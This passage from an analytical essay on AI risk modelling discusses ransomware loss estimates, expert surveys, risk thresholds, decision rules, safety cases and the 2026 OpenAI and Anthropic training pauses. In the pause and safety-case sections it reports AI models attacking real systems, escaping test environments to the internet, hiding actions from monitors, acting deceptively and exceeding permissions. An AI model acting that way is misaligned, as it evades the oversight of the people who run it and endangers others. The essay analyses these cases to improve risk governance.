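The researchers included no factor for safeguards in the ransomware model, assuming that criminals can use everything the AI is capable of. They argue that users could still get around the restrictions on even the leading AI models, and that anyone could add the factor later. This was a fair simplification for estimating what criminals in general might do in 2025. But the researchers also criticize current practice for not showing how much a safeguard reduces risk, and their own model can't measure that reduction either until someone adds the factor.

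The model also barely accounts for defenders, who will use AI too. The researchers expect attackers to adopt it faster, but that can change, and so can the attackers' methods. They mention one ransomware group that used to both lock files and steal data but now increasingly just steals data. They accept that such models will have to be constantly revised and eventually replaced.

The estimates are also weak on extreme losses, because the experts gave ranges around an average, and people find it hard to judge intuitively how much a rare disaster should add to it. The researchers agree that a separate model of extreme cases would probably be more accurate, and that decision-makers may prefer an estimate of the chance that losses exceed a given amount.

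The most basic objection is that no data connects a benchmark score with the number of successful crimes, so the experts might all be wrong. Murray and colleagues reply that controlled trials would be better evidence but are expensive, sometimes impossible, and limited to AI systems that already exist. They also argue that publishing numbers lets critics identify exactly what they dispute. That is a good reason to publish the model but not to rely on its totals, and the researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

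### Asking experts about catastrophes directly

Experts can also estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly, without working through the causal chain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Its examples of catastrophic harm are more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. For 18 of the risks, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm at 10 percent or more if current trends continued. They estimated that with practical countermeasures it would still be above 10 percent for five risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, and above 5 percent for all 24.

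These figures are hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85 percent. Even with countermeasures, 24 independent risks at 5 percent would give 71 percent. The experts may not believe the overall risk is this high, because a single disaster could count under several headings. If all 18 risks always occurred together, the chance would be only 10 percent. A list of separate probabilities doesn't show which risks share a cause, as a causal model would.

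The threshold also combines very different outcomes. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars, so an additional loss of $100 billion is much easier to imagine than a million deaths. An analyst would have to ask about deaths and financial losses separately to get a severity value for the formula.

The ransomware researchers' approach seems more useful for decisions, even though it covers much less of the problem. They can trace a surprising result to a particular input and look for better evidence. The larger survey better shows which risks experts consider neglected, and it includes dangers for which nobody has yet written a convincing causal chain.

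Whichever approach they use, analysts need to find out whose estimates to trust. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests language models as panel members by comparing their estimates with results from three cybersecurity benchmarks and with the judgments of human panels. Such tests can identify a bad estimator with little effort, but someone who predicts benchmark scores well may still be wrong about how many criminals will use a new model.

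Forecasts of events that happen often enough to count would be a better test of the experts. Before an evaluation like AISI's, experts could predict how many of the next 100 runs will include an unsanctioned action, and how many of those actions the safeguards will stop. Within weeks, analysts could compare the predictions with the results and give more weight to the experts who did well. The runs would also provide measurements of two of the factors in the formula.

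## Risk limits for AI and the decisions they would govern

An estimate of expected harm can settle a decision only if someone has said how much harm is too much. AI developers have mostly set limits on capability instead. They list things a model might be able to do, such as breaking into well-protected computers without help, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that can do them. A limit on risk, like the FAA's 0.02 weighted events, applies to the harm that remains after accounting for how much people use the system, how well the safeguards work and how much damage a failure does.

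### What the companies and the EU code limit

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels: a High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical model could introduce new ones. Before OpenAI deploys a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model must have them during development too. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but OpenAI doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades AI companies' safety policies, gave the framework 10 percent on whether it states its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers.

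OpenAI first applied the Critical level to a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The capability level therefore decided only how strict the safeguards had to be. The release depended on the meaning of "sufficiently minimize", which has no numerical definition.

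Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also used capability as a stand-in for risk, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's rule that company councils review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. It also quotes Anthropic's commitment to explain how it has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals "to acceptable levels". Anthropic's commitment is closer to a limit on risk because it covers safeguards as well as capabilities, but the quoted text doesn't define "acceptable". Anthropic now gives this kind of explanation in regular risk reports.

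Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to decide in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, they define measurable tiers, mainly in terms of capabilities, although they may add estimates of risk. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and they may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each company chooses its own tiers, so two signatories could accept very different risks.

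Capability limits may also become part of American law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory "capability-based" safety regulation.

### Proposals for limits on risk

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed limits on risk itself. One such limit might be that a model must not raise the probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. But they considered capabilities much easier to evaluate than risk, so they advised companies to set a risk limit first, use it to work out capability limits, and rely mainly on those for decisions. If risk estimates became more reliable, companies could use the risk limit more directly in decisions.

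For example, in the ransomware model described earlier, the most likely annual loss rises from $103 million with the AI of late 2025 to $196 million with an AI that solves every benchmark task. A regulator that would accept an annual loss of $150 million could look for the benchmark score at which the estimate reaches that figure, and require stronger safeguards for any AI that scores at least that high. Testers would then need to check only the AI's score.

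Later proposals have tried to make the limits more exact. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* advises starting with a few defined scenarios. It also suggests a good test for any limit: whether several evaluators with the same resources would agree that a model had crossed it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that an analyst can update as evidence arrives, to show what it would take to turn a verbal limit into a measurable one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* would express misuse limits as expected harm and replace the companies' separate wordings with a common limit. However, it found too little evidence on biological weapons to set a number, and it uses a different method for the automation of AI research.

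*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the British nuclear industry, which uses two risk limits. A risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Two limits a hundred times apart would suit AI better than a single limit, because an estimate could be quite wrong and still fall in the correct zone.

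Little of this has reached the companies' policies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* found in September 2026 that the limits were still mostly verbal or based on capability. Its example is "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which describes a real danger but is too vague to enforce consistently.

Any numerical limit also needs a unit and a time period. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a harm that is very unlikely in one interaction can be likely over a year of interactions.

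Regulators must also decide which value from an uncertain estimate to compare with the limit. The 90 percent range for ransomware losses with late-2025 AI ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. A limit of $500 million would allow that AI if regulators used the low or most likely value, but forbid it if they used the high value. A cautious regulator would use the high value, while one that wanted to avoid unnecessary rules might prefer the low one.

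### Should the number decide?

A capability limit does not account for exposure. If a company releases a model to a hundred million customers after giving it to a hundred vetted testers, the expected harm rises even though the capability stays the same. A numerical risk limit fixed in advance is also harder to get around. People who have spent a year building a model will be tempted to conclude that its safeguards are sufficient, and with a numerical limit they would at least have to change an input that others can see.

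But that also gives them a reason to change the inputs. When each guess behind an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, a small change to one guess can bring the estimate below the limit, and nobody can prove that the new guess is worse.

The estimate also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no intended solution within its scope. A risk model written before the incidents would probably have omitted this kind of exercise, and so counted its risk as zero.

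For now, risk estimates are best used as the FAA uses them, to inform a decision without determining it. A developer should publish the estimate and its range and compare them with a limit set beforehand. If the developer goes ahead above the limit, someone with authority should sign a written reason. Although the estimate then has less influence on the decision, people also have less reason to manipulate it.

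### What a decision rule would contain

Suppose a company's agent performs a million tasks a day, and the company will accept 0.1 expected serious incidents from a known flaw before it corrects the flaw. These figures are invented, and a real limit would depend on how bad a serious incident is.

The rule needs a threshold for starting a review. The FAA sends a case to its board when the estimated risk reaches two-thirds of a guideline, but estimates of AI risk are often wrong by much more than a third, so a tenth of the limit would be a safer threshold. Any serious event that nobody can explain should also start a review, whatever the estimate.

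Urgent action should have a separate trigger, based on the risk per task rather than the risk across the fleet. Otherwise a product with few customers could run for months with a dangerous flaw. For example, the company might decide to switch the feature off immediately if the estimated rate exceeds one incident per million tasks, and do the risk calculations afterwards.

The board must be able to order this. It should include people whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. It also needs authority over training and internal use as well as sales, since several of the 2026 incidents happened before release.

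Below the urgent level, the time allowed for a fix should depend on how fast the risk accumulates. If the flaw causes one incident in 100 million tasks,

time allowed = 0.1 ÷ (1,000,000 × 10⁻⁸) = 10 days

If the company removes a tool that accounts for 90 percent of the risk, it has 100 days. The FAA starts counting only when its board finds an unsafe condition. An AI company could start counting at the first known event, because it can restrict a model within minutes while it investigates.

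Checking the fix can be much faster than in aviation. Suppose the agent used to attempt the forbidden action once in 10,000 tasks, and a filter stopped nearly all attempts. After the fix, 30,000 tasks without an attempt would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen. At a million tasks a day, that would take about 43 minutes, while the airline with the faulty entertainment units would have needed almost seven years. The result is valid only if the agent hasn't learned to hide its attempts from the monitor.

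### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work in 2026 and later resumed it. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks in artificial environments.

| What the company paused | Why | What it required before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to its RL environments, for about a month from April | New environments arrived faster than staff could check them | A rebuilt system, with each repaired environment certified again |
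| OpenAI: internal access to a long-running model | Failures that earlier tests had not covered | New tests based on the failures, further alignment work and closer monitoring |
| OpenAI: RL training of models meant for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical | Better isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest RL run, until 28 August | The same | New safety and security requirements |
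| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments, for several weeks | Its models' unauthorized access to real systems | A classifier that detects escape attempts, with manual review of some environments |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A model reached the internet through a configuration error | Attacks by its own agents on the defenses, then repairs and no internet access |

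The companies describe the first five pauses in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes the last pause, drawing on a company statement. The companies began the pauses in response to events and capability findings, and ended them after adding new safeguards. Their August and September posts give neither an estimate of expected harm nor a level of risk that would have required a pause.

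OpenAI required evidence that work on Astra was safe, rather than evidence that it was dangerous. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules because it could not "rule out" critical capabilities. EASA similarly treats the possibility of a fatal event as an unsafe condition until someone shows that the event is rare enough.

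OpenAI also has something close to an urgent-action level. When its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff don't need to estimate harm to apply this rule, so they can use it even in the middle of the night. However, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored.

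Stopping work altogether removes the need to calculate a repair time for a training run, because a paused run accumulates no risk, but the models already on sale kept accumulating it. OpenAI says retrospective tests indicate that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That result is useful, but it covers one known attack and doesn't measure how often others would get through.

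The two companies drew different conclusions from the same summer's events. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic had halted parts of its training and testing, so the companies differed partly in how much they halted. Without a shared risk limit, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic's models were less dangerous or the company was willing to accept more risk.

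Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate how high Astra's true rate might be.

The September escape came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so OpenAI's new requirements had left at least one route to the internet open. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that a monitoring model caught the incident. Before the next restart, OpenAI had its own agents try to break out. The Tribune quotes the company as saying that they escaped test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says that it fixed the weaknesses and found no trivial way for agents to escape and hide the escape from its monitors.

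Such attacks are better evidence than a list of completed security tasks, but OpenAI both ran the test and judged the result. In a separate pilot review, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

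OpenAI also canceled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its permissions. A company can require today that each model be at least as well behaved as the last, because this rule needs no estimate of absolute risk. Risk can still rise under this rule, however, if the new model is more capable or does more work.

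### Revising a safety claim after an event

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to older safety-critical industries. If the argument includes a claimed rate, an event in service can make it more or less credible.

Suppose a developer claims that an agent causes at most one serious incident in 100 million tasks, because a filter blocks dangerous actions. If the filter doesn't work as the developer thinks, the rate is one in a million. Before release, reviewers are 95 percent confident in the filter. The agent then causes one incident in its first million tasks. The chance of exactly one incident is

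0.01 × e^(−0.01) = 0.0099 if the filter works

1 × e^(−1) = 0.37 if it doesn't

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the filter doesn't work is now

(0.05 × 0.37) ÷ (0.05 × 0.37 + 0.95 × 0.0099) = 66 percent

After the incident, the expected rate rises from about 6 to about 67 incidents per 100 million tasks. It was already above the claimed maximum, because the 5 percent chance of a useless filter accounted for most of the risk. Reviewers who had started out 99.9 percent confident that the filter worked would now put the chance that it is useless at under 4 percent. Because the result depends on the reviewers' initial confidence, the developer should record that confidence and the reasons for it before release. Otherwise people can decide after an incident that they had been almost certain.

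If the agent then completed five million tasks without an incident, the original reviewers could lower the 66 percent to about 1.4 percent. If monitoring detected only half of all incidents, they could lower it only to about 21 percent. Finding out why the filter failed would usually be quicker than waiting for more data.

Anthropic has already had to revise a non-numerical claim of this kind. In July it said its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It later reran the most serious incident from various points, with stronger signs that the environment was real. The model, Mythos 5, mostly continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

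Anthropic first found three incidents in about 141,000 test transcripts, or one in 47,000. After discovering a fourth in a set it had missed, it searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which brought the rate to about one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower mainly because most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work. In a safety case, it would be very weak evidence about cybersecurity tests with internet access.

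UL 4600, a standard for automated vehicles, ties safety cases to operating data through "safety performance indicators". The developer attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim, and the claim no longer holds as written if the data cross the threshold. For the filter, the claim might be that it stops 99 percent of dangerous actions. It should then miss about two of 200 attempts. If the developer sets the threshold at six misses, a filter that meets the claim has less than a 2 percent chance of reaching it, while one that stops only 95 percent has more than a 90 percent chance. Reviewers could learn that the claim is false before any miss has caused harm.

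Cârlan and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar system for language models in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. Software would link each claim to current evidence and flag the claims affected by a new test result or incident, so that staff could revise the argument or restrict the model. They demonstrated the system on a template for cyberattack capabilities, so it is unclear how well it would work with messy data from millions of users. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed problems that still needed research, including when and how to update a case after deployment.

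OpenAI has begun to use parts of this idea for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier RL run continues, and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure. A colleague who did not help write the safety case writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Any senior reviewer can then veto the run. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI must be ready to pause all affected training immediately.

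The dissent report and the individual veto are stricter than the FAA's board procedure, in which the branch manager makes the decision when members disagree. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of finished models, which would produce most of the operating data.

Some of this is already in use. The Insider reports that OpenAI's Control Room, a central system for supervising research, requires an approved safety justification for every task in which a model acts as an agent. It can stop a model within 35 seconds, and it blocks all requests if it breaks down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that models now need a safety review before they move from research to internal use, and again before they go to customers. But no developer of general-purpose models appears to have published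 a safety case with a numerical claim and then revised that claim because of field data.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that safety cases can control the pace of AI development yet. He argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors under commercial pressure would approve bad cases. He adds that a company can create danger without deploying anything, for instance if someone steals its methods. As a stopgap, he suggests legal limits that don't require a risk estimate, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research.

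Westover's alternative, a fixed delay, also has drawbacks. It holds back a harmless model as long as a dangerous one, and he accepts that pausing for too long could let an adversary get ahead. But he is right that a safety case isn't enough on its own while its estimates are so poor. A company could adopt a fixed delay and still collect the exposure figures, incident counts and filter results that a better safety case would need.
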